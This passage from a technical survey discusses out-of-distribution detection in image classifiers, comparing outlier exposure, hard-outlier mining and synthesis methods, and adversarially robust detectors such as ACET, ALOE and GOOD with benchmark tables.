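A simpler explanation for DOE's gains is that perturbing the weights makes the network less sensitive to small weight changes, as many regularisation methods do, without supplying any useful new outliers. In 2021 Pierre Foret and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it at the original weights. The aim is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, and the method often improves accuracy on ordinary test data.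 DOE's worst-case-risk version is essentially this procedure applied only to the outlier loss, with a moving average and a random step length added. The W-DOE paper cites Foret and colleagues and acknowledges that training with parameter noise can make models more robust in general.

Several of the ablations fit this explanation. Random noise helps even though it involves no search for difficult outliers. Searching more thoroughly for the worst case helps little. FPR95 is 25.59% with one search step and 24.54% with ten, with no clear trend in between. If DOE worked by finding the most damaging outliers, a better search should help more. Perturbing only the first of the network's three blocks has almost no benefit (35.76%), although that block is nearest to the image, where changing the weights is most like changing the input.

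The advantage of a searched perturbation over a random one doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct, because the perturbation found by search in sharpness-aware minimisation would also be expected to outperform noise. The identity $W(I+\alpha A)z = W[(I+\alpha A)z]$ doesn't distinguish them either, because it allows the same calculation for a single layer to be described as a perturbed layer or as transformed data.

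DAL offers some support for the idea that new outliers help. It displaces features without perturbing the weights, and still lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 13.46 points relative to OE when both use MSP as the score. But training on displaced features also smooths the model's output around each surrogate, which is another form of regularisation.

Two experiments that the DOE paper does not report would better separate the explanations. The first would perturb the weights for the ID loss as well. If regularisation is responsible for DOE's gains, this should help about as much as DOE does, but if new outliers are responsible, there is no reason to expect the ID perturbation to help. The second would measure the distance between the surrogates' features and those of the test outliers before and after the perturbation. If the perturbation doesn't bring them closer, it is hard to see how it could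 be closing the OOD distribution gap.

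## Benchmark results for outlier exposure and for harder outliers

DOE's perturbations are hard to interpret because they never produce an image to inspect. Other methods make the outliers harder more directly, by picking difficult ones from a large pool or creating new ones. Their papers usually measure success as improvement over plain OE.

### The original outlier exposure experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues took five image classifiers, measured how well MSP detected outliers, and then fine-tuned copies with OE and measured again. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent:

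| ID data | Surrogates | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

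This study's FPR95 figures are not comparable with the later ones because it treats outliers as the positive class. OE also improved outlier detection on text, where using Wikipedia sentences as surrogates raised AUROC for a movie-review classifier from 61.6% to 89.3%.

The same study tested synthetic outliers from a generative network designed to produce samples near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, these outliers raised FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC improved slightly. Fine-tuning that network on real surrogate outliers then reduced FPR95 to 11.8%.

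The diversity of the outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from CIFAR-100, and the area under the precision-recall curve (another measure of detection, higher is better) rose from 78.5% with 10 classes of outliers to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images barely reduced detection performance.

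Surrogates did not have to resemble the test outliers, as the emoji result described earlier shows. But for text, it helped to make the surrogates look more like the ID data, because otherwise the network could rely on superficial cues. In a small experiment, giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise. The same trade-off recurs in later work on hard outliers.

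The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, one of these surrogate sets, withdrew it in 2020 because it contained biased and offensive material. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) uses the common replacement, 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset that Hendrycks and colleagues prepared. The change seems to have done little harm to plain OE's performance. On CIFAR-100 with the same six test sets, one paper reports an FPR95 of 49.2% with the old set and another reports 47.1% with the new one.

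### From the average to the hardest outliers

Suppose a pool contains five surrogate outliers, and three models have these losses on them:

| Outlier | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static noise | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| House number | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Beach | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Wolf | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Pickup truck | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| **Mean of all five** | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
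| **Mean of the top two** | 1.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| **Maximum** | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The mean favours A, the mean of the top two favours B and the maximum favours C. Averaging over the hardest $k$ of $n$ outliers equals the worst-case risk over all reweightings of the pool that give no outlier a weight above $1/k$. Changing $k$ therefore moves the objective between expected risk ($k=n$) and the full worst case ($k=1$).

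Like the other reweighting methods, this one cannot cover kinds of outlier that the pool lacks, and it doesn't subtract the best achievable loss, as regret would. If the "pickup truck" is an ordinary truck that was included in the pool by mistake, the maximum selects C, which is mediocre on everything, because of an image that the classifier should recognise. A crude remedy is to skip the hardest outlier and average the next two, which gives 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.0 for C, so B is selected.

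### Mining a pool

The crude remedy is essentially what Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, propose. ATOM stands for adversarial training with informative outlier mining. Its classifier has an extra output for "outlier", and each epoch goes as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the surrogate pool.
2. Compute the probability that the current model gives to "outlier" for each image.
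3. Sort the images from hardest (lowest probability) to easiest, skip the hardest share $q$, and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train on these and the ID data. (ATOM also perturbs half of the outliers in each batch adversarially.)

With $q=0$, this is the average over the hardest quarter of the pool, except that the ranking is up to an epoch old. The next table shows FPR95 on unperturbed outliers for several values of $q$. The last column shows results for the same adversarial training with randomly drawn outliers.

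| ID data | $q=0$ | $0.125$ | $0.25$ | $0.5$ | $0.75$ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.07 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 2.91 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24 | 1.69 | 2.34 | 4.03 | 5.35 | 2.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.38 | 26.91 | 32.43 | 32.30 | 38.56 | 51.50 |

Training on the hardest outliers ($q=0$) works best for house numbers, but not for CIFAR. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the web collection, which contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images but not of house numbers. When they used ImageNet-RC instead, a variant of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, $q=0$ was best for all three datasets.

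No simple explanation quite fits the CIFAR-100 row, though. Hardness can't be the whole explanation, because even the easiest quarter of the pool beats a random draw by 13 points. Near-duplicates can't be either, because $q=0$ includes the most of them and still beats a random draw. Some of the pattern may be noise, since the table gives only one figure per setting.

Mining alone helps against ordinary image corruptions such as blur, but not against attacks that slightly change each outlier's pixels. On CIFAR-10, such an attack raises OE's FPR95 from 3.66% to 99.94%, and mining alone gives 99.90%. Adversarial training on random outliers reduces FPR95 under attack to 44.31%, and adding mining reduces it further to 20.55%. Under ordinary corruptions, FPR95 is 56.25% with OE and 30.58% with mining alone.

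Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, select outliers near the boundary instead of the ones that the model gets most wrong. POEM keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over plausible linear boundaries between ID inputs and outliers in the network's feature space. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Draw one boundary $w$ at random from the posterior.
2. Compute $w^\top\phi(x)$ for every outlier in the pool, where $\phi(x)$ is its feature vector. A large positive value means "clearly an outlier" and a large negative one "clearly ID".
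3. Keep the outliers whose value is closest to zero.
4. Train for an epoch, and update the posterior with the new features.

Suppose three outliers have values of $-4$, $0.2$ and $4$. ATOM with $q=0$ would train on the first, which the model gives only a 2% chance of being an outlier, while POEM would train on the second. POEM therefore doesn't strictly move towards the worst case, and it should avoid many near-duplicates without a skip parameter. Drawing a new boundary each time also brings in outliers that a single best-guess boundary would never select. Ming and colleagues report that POEM's FPR95 was lower than that of greedy mining, in relative terms, by 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100.

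Both methods can still concentrate on one kind of outlier. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, sorted surrogates into six clusters and found that greedy selection took nearly twice as many from one cluster as from another. They then trained on equal-sized subsets, one spread evenly over the clusters and one from a single cluster, and the even subset gave a much lower FPR95. (A single cluster is a far more extreme bias than greedy selection produces, so this test probably overstates the problem.)

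Diverse outlier sampling (DOS) clusters each batch of candidate outliers by their features and trains on the hardest outlier from each cluster. It first rescales all feature vectors to the same length, because long vectors, which tend to belong to confident predictions, would otherwise dominate the clustering. DOS in effect takes the worst case within each cluster and averages across clusters.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with two surrogate pools. "Energy loss" is a variant of OE that acts on a combined score of all the logits, and "greedy mining" is ATOM without its adversarial part. The figures are FPR95, averaged over six test sets:

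| Method | 300K Random Images | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|
| OE | 47.1 | 10.0 |
| Energy loss | 37.7 | 9.4 |
| Greedy mining | 50.2 | 8.0 |
| POEM | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| DOS | 24.4 | 3.2 |

Greedy mining and POEM do worse than OE with the first pool and better with the second. Changing the pool makes the biggest difference in the table, improving OE by 37 points without any mining. Part of that gain is probably an artefact. With ImageNet-RC, OE makes practically no errors on LSUN-R and iSUN, two test sets of scenes, most likely because the surrogates share some low-level image processing with both.

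Greedy mining's rank in the first column depends on the same two test sets. Without them, its average FPR95 is 44.6%, compared with 47.1% for OE. The two sets also account for much of DOS's lead, which is about 38 points on each. On Places365, DOS is five points worse than OE.

### When mining saves data

Chen and colleagues support mining with a theorem about Gaussian data. ID inputs form a round cloud in $d$ dimensions, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. The hard part is locating the centre. If $\gamma$ measures the margin between ID inputs and outliers, the designer needs about $d/\gamma^2$ ID examples without surrogates, and about $d/\gamma^4$ with suitable surrogates all around the cloud. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\gamma^2=10$, the surrogates reduce the number of ID examples needed from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

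Mining becomes necessary when most of the pool is useless. Very distant outliers lie outside any sensible ball, so they don't help to choose between centres. ID inputs in the pool do harm because a well-placed ball contains them, and training counts that as an error. The proof therefore uses only surrogates whose distance from a first estimate of the centre falls within a band, which removes both groups.

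The theorem reduces the number of ID examples needed, but not the number of outliers. The number of surrogates it requires grows like $e^{C\gamma^4}$, where $C$ is a large constant. In the example above $\gamma^4=100, so even $C=1$ would mean more than $10^{43}$ surrogates. That many are sufficient but not necessary. If the near outliers surround the cloud perfectly evenly, a simpler estimator needs only roughly ten million when 1% of the pool is near. Still, the theorem is more useful for explaining why easy outliers don't help than for deciding how much data to collect.

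Ming and colleagues likewise argue that outliers near the boundary improve sample efficiency. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose ID inputs follow $N(0,1)$, 1% of the surrogate outliers follow $N(3,1)$ (the near outliers), and the rest follow $N(10,1)$. A detector that learns the density ratio exactly, with equal weight on ID data and surrogates, puts its boundary at 3.04 and misses 51% of the near outliers. If mining keeps only the near outliers, the boundary moves to 1.5 and the detector misses 7% of them. Training on 100 near outliers takes 100 mined examples or about 10,000 random ones. Mining still requires collecting and scoring about 10,000 candidates, so it reduces training steps but not collection. It also raises the false alarm rate on ID inputs from 0.1% to 7%, which is a poor tradeoff if nearly all the outliers met in deployment are far from the ID data.

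### Making new outliers

If the pool lacks useful outliers, one can try to manufacture them. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021), or MixOE, blends each ID image with a surrogate pixel by pixel and blends the target in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = m\,x_{\text{ID}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{s}}, \qquad \tilde y = m\,y + (1-m)\,U.$$

The share $m$ is random. With ten classes and $m=0.7$, the target gives the correct class a probability of 0.73 and each other class 0.03. The model should thus lose confidence gradually as the mixture shifts from an ID image to an outlier. This target is less strict than labelling every mixture an outlier, so MixOE doesn't simply make ordinary OE as hard as possible.

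*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) blends the network's logits for the two images instead of the pixels. By itself this was worse than MixOE on all three datasets (birds, aircraft and butterflies) at the standard setting. A second term, which requires the logits of the blended image to match the blend of the logits, helped much more. On birds it cut MixOE's FPR95 from 3.50% to 0.37%, though accuracy also fell from 84.9% to 79.6%. Near-perfect detection of unseen species is surprising from a network that misidentifies about one in five known birds, so these figures need replication before anyone relies on them.

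*VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, needs no surrogates. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each ID class, draws feature vectors from the low-probability region of that Gaussian, and trains the model to treat them as outliers. The thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which includes VOS as a chapter, reports that VOS reduced FPR95 on object detectors by up to 9.36% compared with the previous best method.

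*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (DivOE, 2023) extrapolates from real surrogate outliers during fine-tuning. It perturbs them adversarially to make them harder for the current model, then trains on the results. The motivation is that designers rarely know which outliers lie near the true boundary, and a limited collection may contain few of them.

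### Why harder outliers can do worse

Two of these methods, MixOE and VOS, do worse than OE in the DOE paper's comparison on CIFAR-100. FPR95 is 45.68% for OE, 52.04% for MixOE and 73.43% for VOS. There are at least three possible explanations, and some evidence supports each.

The new outliers may be too close to the ID data. Shinohara and colleagues tested this fairly directly by varying how MixOE draws $m$. At their setting of 0.3, only about a quarter of the mixtures contain between 25% and 75% of the ID image, and the rest are almost entirely one image. At a setting of 10, about 98% are in that range. The heavier mixing made detection worse, raising FPR95 from 1.63% to 8.12% on birds, from 1.04% to 3.30% on aircraft and from 1.30% to 4.30% on butterflies, while accuracy rose by about one point.

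VOS may have a similar problem, because in many dimensions even an unlikely draw from a Gaussian is not much farther from the centre than a typical one. With 128 independent features of standard deviation 1, a typical ID input lies about 11.3 units from its class centre, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 14 units away.

The second explanation is lack of diversity, which applies mainly to VOS. In this comparison, OE trains on hundreds of thousands of real photographs as outliers, while VOS uses none. The result is therefore better evidence that real surrogates help than that hard ones don't, and it agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding on generated outliers.

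Some comparisons are also unfair because the methods differ in score or tuning. POEM uses an energy loss, so the fair test of its mining is against the same loss without mining, not against OE. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 17.81% for POEM and 18.15% for the energy loss alone, a difference well within the variation between runs, and 13.76% for OE. POEM does worse than OE there because of its loss, not its mining. In the DOS comparison, POEM's classification accuracy with 300K Random Images was 63.4%, compared with 74.4% for OE, which suggests that the settings did not suit POEM.

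MixOE is sensitive to the training recipe too. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network for ten epochs and found that MixOE and OE performed about equally on CIFAR-10 (13.57% and 13.76%). In another paper's 100-epoch runs, which used somewhat different test sets, OE had 13.13% and MixOE had 33.84%.

### Near and far outliers under one protocol

Those 100-epoch runs follow *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark built to end this kind of confusion. It standardizes the datasets and evaluation and includes results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, the standard thousand-class dataset. It also separates near-OOD test sets, whose content resembles the ID classes, from far-OOD sets such as digits, textures and scenes. Most of the older CIFAR comparisons used only far-OOD sets.

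*AOE* used this protocol to compare average-loss and worst-case methods. Its FPR95 figures are means over several runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers (MSP) | 48.17 | 31.72 | 54.80 | 58.70 | 54.82 | 35.43 |
| OE | 19.84 | 13.13 | 30.73 | 54.82 | 52.55 | 35.18 |
| MixOE | 51.45 | 33.84 | 55.22 | 63.88 | 57.95 | 40.12 |
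| DOE | 20.39 | 15.59 | 37.84 | 45.38 | 54.14 | 37.60 |
| DAL | 20.91 | 21.40 | 35.28 | 47.33 | 51.85 | 35.76 |
| AOE | 17.44 | 10.62 | 30.09 | 46.12 | 50.83 | 33.08 |

(For MixOE on near ImageNet-200 outliers, another table in the paper prints 86.79. Only 57.95 agrees with the average that the paper reports, so the other figure must be a misprint.)

These results come from the AOE paper, so AOE's lead deserves some caution. There is no obvious reason the comparison would favour OE over DOE and DAL, however, and OE beats both in four of the six columns. DAL is slightly better than OE on near outliers for ImageNet-200. On far outliers for CIFAR-100, DOE beats OE by 9.4 points and DAL beats it by 7.5.

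The OOD distribution gap may partly explain that exception. The surrogates for CIFAR are 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and one of the two near test sets consists of other Tiny ImageNet classes. The gap is therefore small for near outliers and large for digits and textures. Worst-case training should help when the gap is large and hurt when it is small, and on CIFAR-100 it does both. But on CIFAR-10, with the same surrogates and the same far test sets, DOE and DAL are worse than OE, so the gap can't be the only factor.

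AOE gets the same improvement on far CIFAR-100 outliers without searching for a worst case. It still minimises an average loss, but replaces OE's uniform target with a softened version of the model's own prediction. Combining DAL with AOE's targets gives 41.59% on the far outliers, the lowest figure of any combination in the paper, and 32.16% on the near ones.

On ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 classes, training on outliers hardly helps. OE improves on MSP by 2.3 points for near outliers and 0.3 for far ones, but its AUROC on far outliers is lower than without outlier training (88.21% against 90.13%). DOE's accuracy drops to 79.87%, about six points below OE's, whereas the DOE paper found almost no loss on ImageNet. This again suggests that the paper's settings did not carry over.

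### ImageNet-1K

Harder outliers do no better when all thousand ImageNet classes are ID data. Shen and colleagues used a large set of other ImageNet classes as surrogates and tested on plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures. RecOE is their method, and Mahalanobis++ is a post-hoc score based on distances between features.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 75.23 | 76.67 | 68.72 |
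| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 49.54 | 88.14 | 68.72 |
| OE | 61.94 | 81.58 | 75.90 |
| Energy loss | 66.94 | 79.93 | 74.19 |
| POEM | 67.81 | 79.36 | 74.21 |
| MixOE | 70.12 | 78.85 | 76.18 |
| DivOE | 60.12 | 81.96 | 75.73 |
| RecOE | 36.32 | 91.06 | 75.69 |

POEM's mining again does not improve on the energy loss alone, and MixOE is eight points worse than OE. DivOE is the only harder-outlier method that beats OE, by 1.8 points here and 2.1 on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis++ beats all of these methods and uses no outliers. Fine-tuning with OE also increased accuracy by seven points, so the original network evidently had room to improve, and some of OE's advantage over MSP may come from the extra training instead of the outliers.

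RecOE's much larger gain over OE comes mostly from using the network's features differently and has little to do with hard outliers. RecOE learns two low-dimensional subspaces of those features, one that reconstructs ID inputs well and one that reconstructs the surrogates well, and scores an input by the difference between its two reconstruction errors. Its losses are ordinary sums over the training data. Even when the original network is frozen and training adjusts only the two subspaces, FPR95 is 46.78%, lower than for any other outlier-trained method in the comparison.

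RecOE is especially strong on near outliers, where its FPR95 is 41.18%, compared with 63.25% for the next best method. On far outliers, it trails Mahalanobis++ by 3.5 points. Its advantage also depends on the surrogates. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as surrogates, RecOE's FPR95 was 5.6 points better than OE's, but its AUROC was five points worse.

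## Tests in which the outliers are deliberately perturbed

A detector can flag a photograph and then accept an altered copy that a person can't tell from the original. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of a chimpanzee photograph shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OE. The classifier has low confidence on the original, but changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range is enough to make it overconfident.

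This happens because OE lowers the loss at each surrogate but does not limit how steeply the loss rises nearby. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of these numbers, that every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5, and that the gap is zero for some outlier. If every number changes by 1/255, which is one brightness level, and the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and the gap typically moves by about 0.11. If the sign of each change matches its weight, the gap grows to 6.0, and the top probability of a two-class model goes from 0.50 to 0.998. Ordinary test images almost never contain such a coordinated change, so ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem.

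### Scoring the worst version of each input

These tests replace each input with the worst version of it in a small set, usually all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ (on a scale from 0 to 1). For an outlier, the worst version is the one that looks most familiar to the detector. For an ID input, it is the one that looks least familiar. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, who also developed ATOM, define the robust detection error as

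$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ID}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{x+\delta\text{ flagged}\}\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{O}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{x+\delta\text{ accepted}\}\Big],$$

where $D_{\text{O}}$ is the distribution of test outliers and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is inside the average, so every input gets its own worst case, and all inputs still count equally.

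A Wasserstein ball limits only the *average* movement of the outliers, so its worst case differs from that of a per-input limit. Suppose four outliers lie at distances of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 5 from the region that a detector accepts. If each may move by at most 1, only the first can enter the region, and the detector misses 25%. If they may move by 1 on average, their total movement can be 4, which is enough for the first three to enter, and the detector misses 75%. The per-input version is also a worst-case risk, over the distributions produced by moving each input by at most $\epsilon$. But that set is much narrower, and it contains only slightly altered copies of the same pictures in the same proportions.

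A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 50%, and no perturbation can change that. A detector whose AUROC falls below 50% under attack therefore does worse than one that ignores the image. The AUROC also depends on which inputs the test perturbs. If an ID input scores 0.90, an outlier scores 0.50 and a perturbation can shift either score by 0.25, then perturbing only one of them leaves the ranking correct. Perturbing both can reverse it, with the ID input at 0.65 and the outlier at 0.75.

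Nobody can try every image in the set, so the tests search for the worst one by following the gradient for some number of steps. The search may miss it, so the resulting AUROC is an upper limit on the true worst-case AUROC, and a stronger search could lower it.

### ACET and perturbed noise

Hein and colleagues followed their theorem about overconfidence with a training method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Its objective is

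$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{ID}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{s}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_k\log p_k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The inner step starts from a surrogate outlier and repeatedly nudges its pixels to raise the network's highest class probability, staying within the allowed set. The outer step then updates the network to lower its confidence on the resulting image. In-distribution inputs stay unperturbed.

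The surrogates in the original experiments were smoothed noise images, half of them made by shuffling the pixels of training images. Because noise looks nothing like a photograph, Hein and colleagues could allow a large $\epsilon$ of 0.3 without turning an outlier into an ID image. They also trained a version that lowers confidence on the same noise without the inner search, so the comparison isolates the min-max step. These are the AUROC figures with CIFAR-10 as ID data:

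| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Noise, no search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Perturbed noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

The search took detection of perturbed noise from total failure to near perfection, but changed AUROC on unperturbed photographs by less than a point. The effect was somewhat larger for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on house numbers, where AUROC rose from 87.4% to 91.2%, but on CIFAR-10 images the same classifier improved only from 71.1% to 72.0%. ACET did not harm classification on CIFAR-10, where test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% under ordinary training.

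### ALOE and perturbations on both sides

ACET doesn't train against perturbations that make an ID image look unfamiliar. A stop sign that the detector wrongly rejects can be as dangerous as a mailbox that it takes for a stop sign. Chen and colleagues therefore perturb both kinds of input in adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure (ALOE):

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{ID}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{s}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

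For each ID image, the inner step looks for the version that the network classifies worst. For each surrogate, it looks for the version whose prediction is furthest from uniform. With $\epsilon=0$ this is OE. Chen and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as surrogates, $\lambda=0.5$, and an $\epsilon$ of 1/255. They also tested partial versions of the objective. The results for CIFAR-10 are averages over six outlier sets, from one training run each, and the attacks perturb ID inputs and outliers alike:

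| Training | FPR95 | AUROC | FPR95, attacked | AUROC, attacked | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 4.47 | 98.54 | 99.99 | 25.13 | 94.59 |
| Perturbed ID inputs, no outliers | 66.99 | 87.23 | 98.44 | 66.73 | 92.97 |
| Perturbed ID inputs, ordinary OE | 10.46 | 97.76 | 88.91 | 78.39 | 93.35 |
| ALOE | 5.47 | 98.34 | 53.99 | 91.26 | 93.89 |

Perturbing the in-distribution (ID) inputs and perturbing the outliers both contribute. Perturbing both, rather than only the ID inputs, raises AUROC under attack by 13 points and also improves detection without an attack.

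The paper's headline improvement of 58.4% is the difference in AUROC points between OE and ALOE when both use ODIN, a post-hoc score that rescales the logits and adjusts each input slightly before scoring it. Under attack, AUROC rises from 34.29% with OE to 92.69% with ALOE. Without ODIN the difference is larger, at 66 points, because OE's AUROC is lower. The better ALOE detector still accepts 41.59% of attacked outliers at the 95% threshold. On CIFAR-100, AUROC improves by 46.59 points, but the detector accepts 88.50% of attacked outliers, which would make it useless against a real opponent.

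ALOE's disadvantages are also larger on CIFAR-100. Compared with OE, it raises FPR95 on ordinary outliers from 56.49% to 61.99% and lowers accuracy from 74.45% to 71.62%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding changes are only 1.0 and 0.7 points.

A detector with a single threshold illustrates part of the trade-off. Suppose ID inputs come from $N(0,1)$, outliers come from $N(4,1)$, and an opponent can move each outlier by up to 0.5. The best threshold then shifts from 2 to 1.75, which raises false alarms on unperturbed ID inputs from 2.3% to 4.0%. The new threshold also makes the detector more vulnerable to perturbed ID inputs. If the opponent can move these by the same amount, false alarms reach 10.6%, compared with 6.7% at the old threshold.

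ACET and ALOE also reflect different views of how to treat a perturbed ID image. Hein and colleagues consider it a success that ACET often has low confidence in such images. Chen and colleagues argue that a cat with imperceptibly altered pixels is still a cat, so the detector should accept it and the classifier should label it correctly. Their view fits the definition of an outlier used here, but a designer who mainly wants to catch tampering might reasonably prefer Hein and colleagues' view.

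### A provable bound in place of a search

An attack searches for the worst point near an outlier and can miss it, so a detector that withstands one attack may fail against another. Guaranteed OOD detection (GOOD), a method by Bitterwolf and colleagues, instead computes an upper bound on the confidence over the whole set around an outlier and trains the network to lower that bound.

The computation is interval bound propagation. If $\underline z$ and $\overline z$ are lower and upper limits on the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, its outputs cannot exceed

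$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max(W,0)\,\overline z+\min(W,0)\,\underline z+b\big).$$

Positive weights multiply the upper limits, and negative weights multiply the lower ones. Swapping the two gives the lower limit on the outputs.

Take an outlier $x=(0.6,\,0.4)$ with $\epsilon=0.1$, so that $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The layer has two units:

1. The first unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$. Its upper limit is $2(0.7)-0.3=1.1$ and its lower limit is $2(0.5)-0.5=0.5$.
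2. The second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2)$. Its upper limit is $0.7-2(0.3)=0.1$. The lower limit before ReLU is $0.5-2(0.5)=-0.5$, which ReLU turns into 0.
3. Suppose the gap between the two logits is the first unit minus twice the second. It then lies between $0.5-2(0.1)=0.3$ and $1.1-2(0)=1.1$.
4. A gap of at most 1.1 means that the top probability is at most 0.750 anywhere in the set.

The model's confidence in the unperturbed outlier is 0.690, and its true maximum over the set is 0.741, so the bound is valid but slightly loose. It is loose because the calculation treats the units as independent. The first unit reaches 1.1 only where $x_2=0.3$, but there the second unit is at 0.1, not 0. In a deep network, such errors compound from layer to layer, and the bound is useless unless training keeps it tight.

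GOOD therefore includes the bound in the training loss. If $g$ is the largest upper bound on the difference between any two logits, the loss on an outlier is $\log(g^2/2+1)$, which is 0.47 in the example. The logarithm keeps this loss from overwhelming the classification term early in training, when $g$ can be enormous. A $g$ of 1,000 adds only 13.1 to the loss.

As with mining, surrogates that nearly duplicate ID images are a problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore rank the surrogates in each batch and apply the bound only to the easiest share, which is 80% in GOOD₈₀. The rest get the same loss with $\epsilon=0$. This is a crude substitute for regret, since it avoids penalizing the classifier for lacking guarantees that no useful classifier could provide.

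With CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 as test outliers and $\epsilon=0.01$, the results are:

| Training | AUROC | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 90.1 |
| OE | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 90.1 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 90.1 |

(Only the outliers are perturbed, and ACET uses photographs as surrogates here instead of noise.)

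The true AUROC under the worst perturbation lies between the guaranteed figure and the figure measured under attack. For GOOD₁₀₀ that interval is half a point wide. For ACET it runs from 0 to 74.5%, although the attack used many steps and restarts, which makes the upper end more plausible. On this pair of datasets, the guarantee brings little benefit for a large loss in ordinary AUROC. GOOD₈₀, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call arguably the best compromise for CIFAR-10, has an ordinary AUROC seven points below OE's, and its AUROC under attack is below the 50% that a constant score would get.

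The guarantee is much stronger when ID data and outliers are easy to tell apart. For a house-number classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images with $\epsilon=0.03$, GOOD₁₀₀ has an AUROC of 99.7% without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% under attack. The corresponding figures for OE are 100.0% and zero. GOOD₁₀₀ also classifies slightly more accurately than OE, at 96.3% against 95.5%.

GOOD loses almost no accuracy, which is unusual for certified training. Certifying the *classification* of CIFAR-10 images with the same technique, at a slightly smaller $\epsilon$, gave an accuracy of 71.2%. The difference is probably because GOOD trains the network to be flat only around outliers. The network can remain as steep as necessary around ID images, where it has to separate similar classes. As a result, GOOD offers no guarantee against perturbations that make the detector reject ID inputs.

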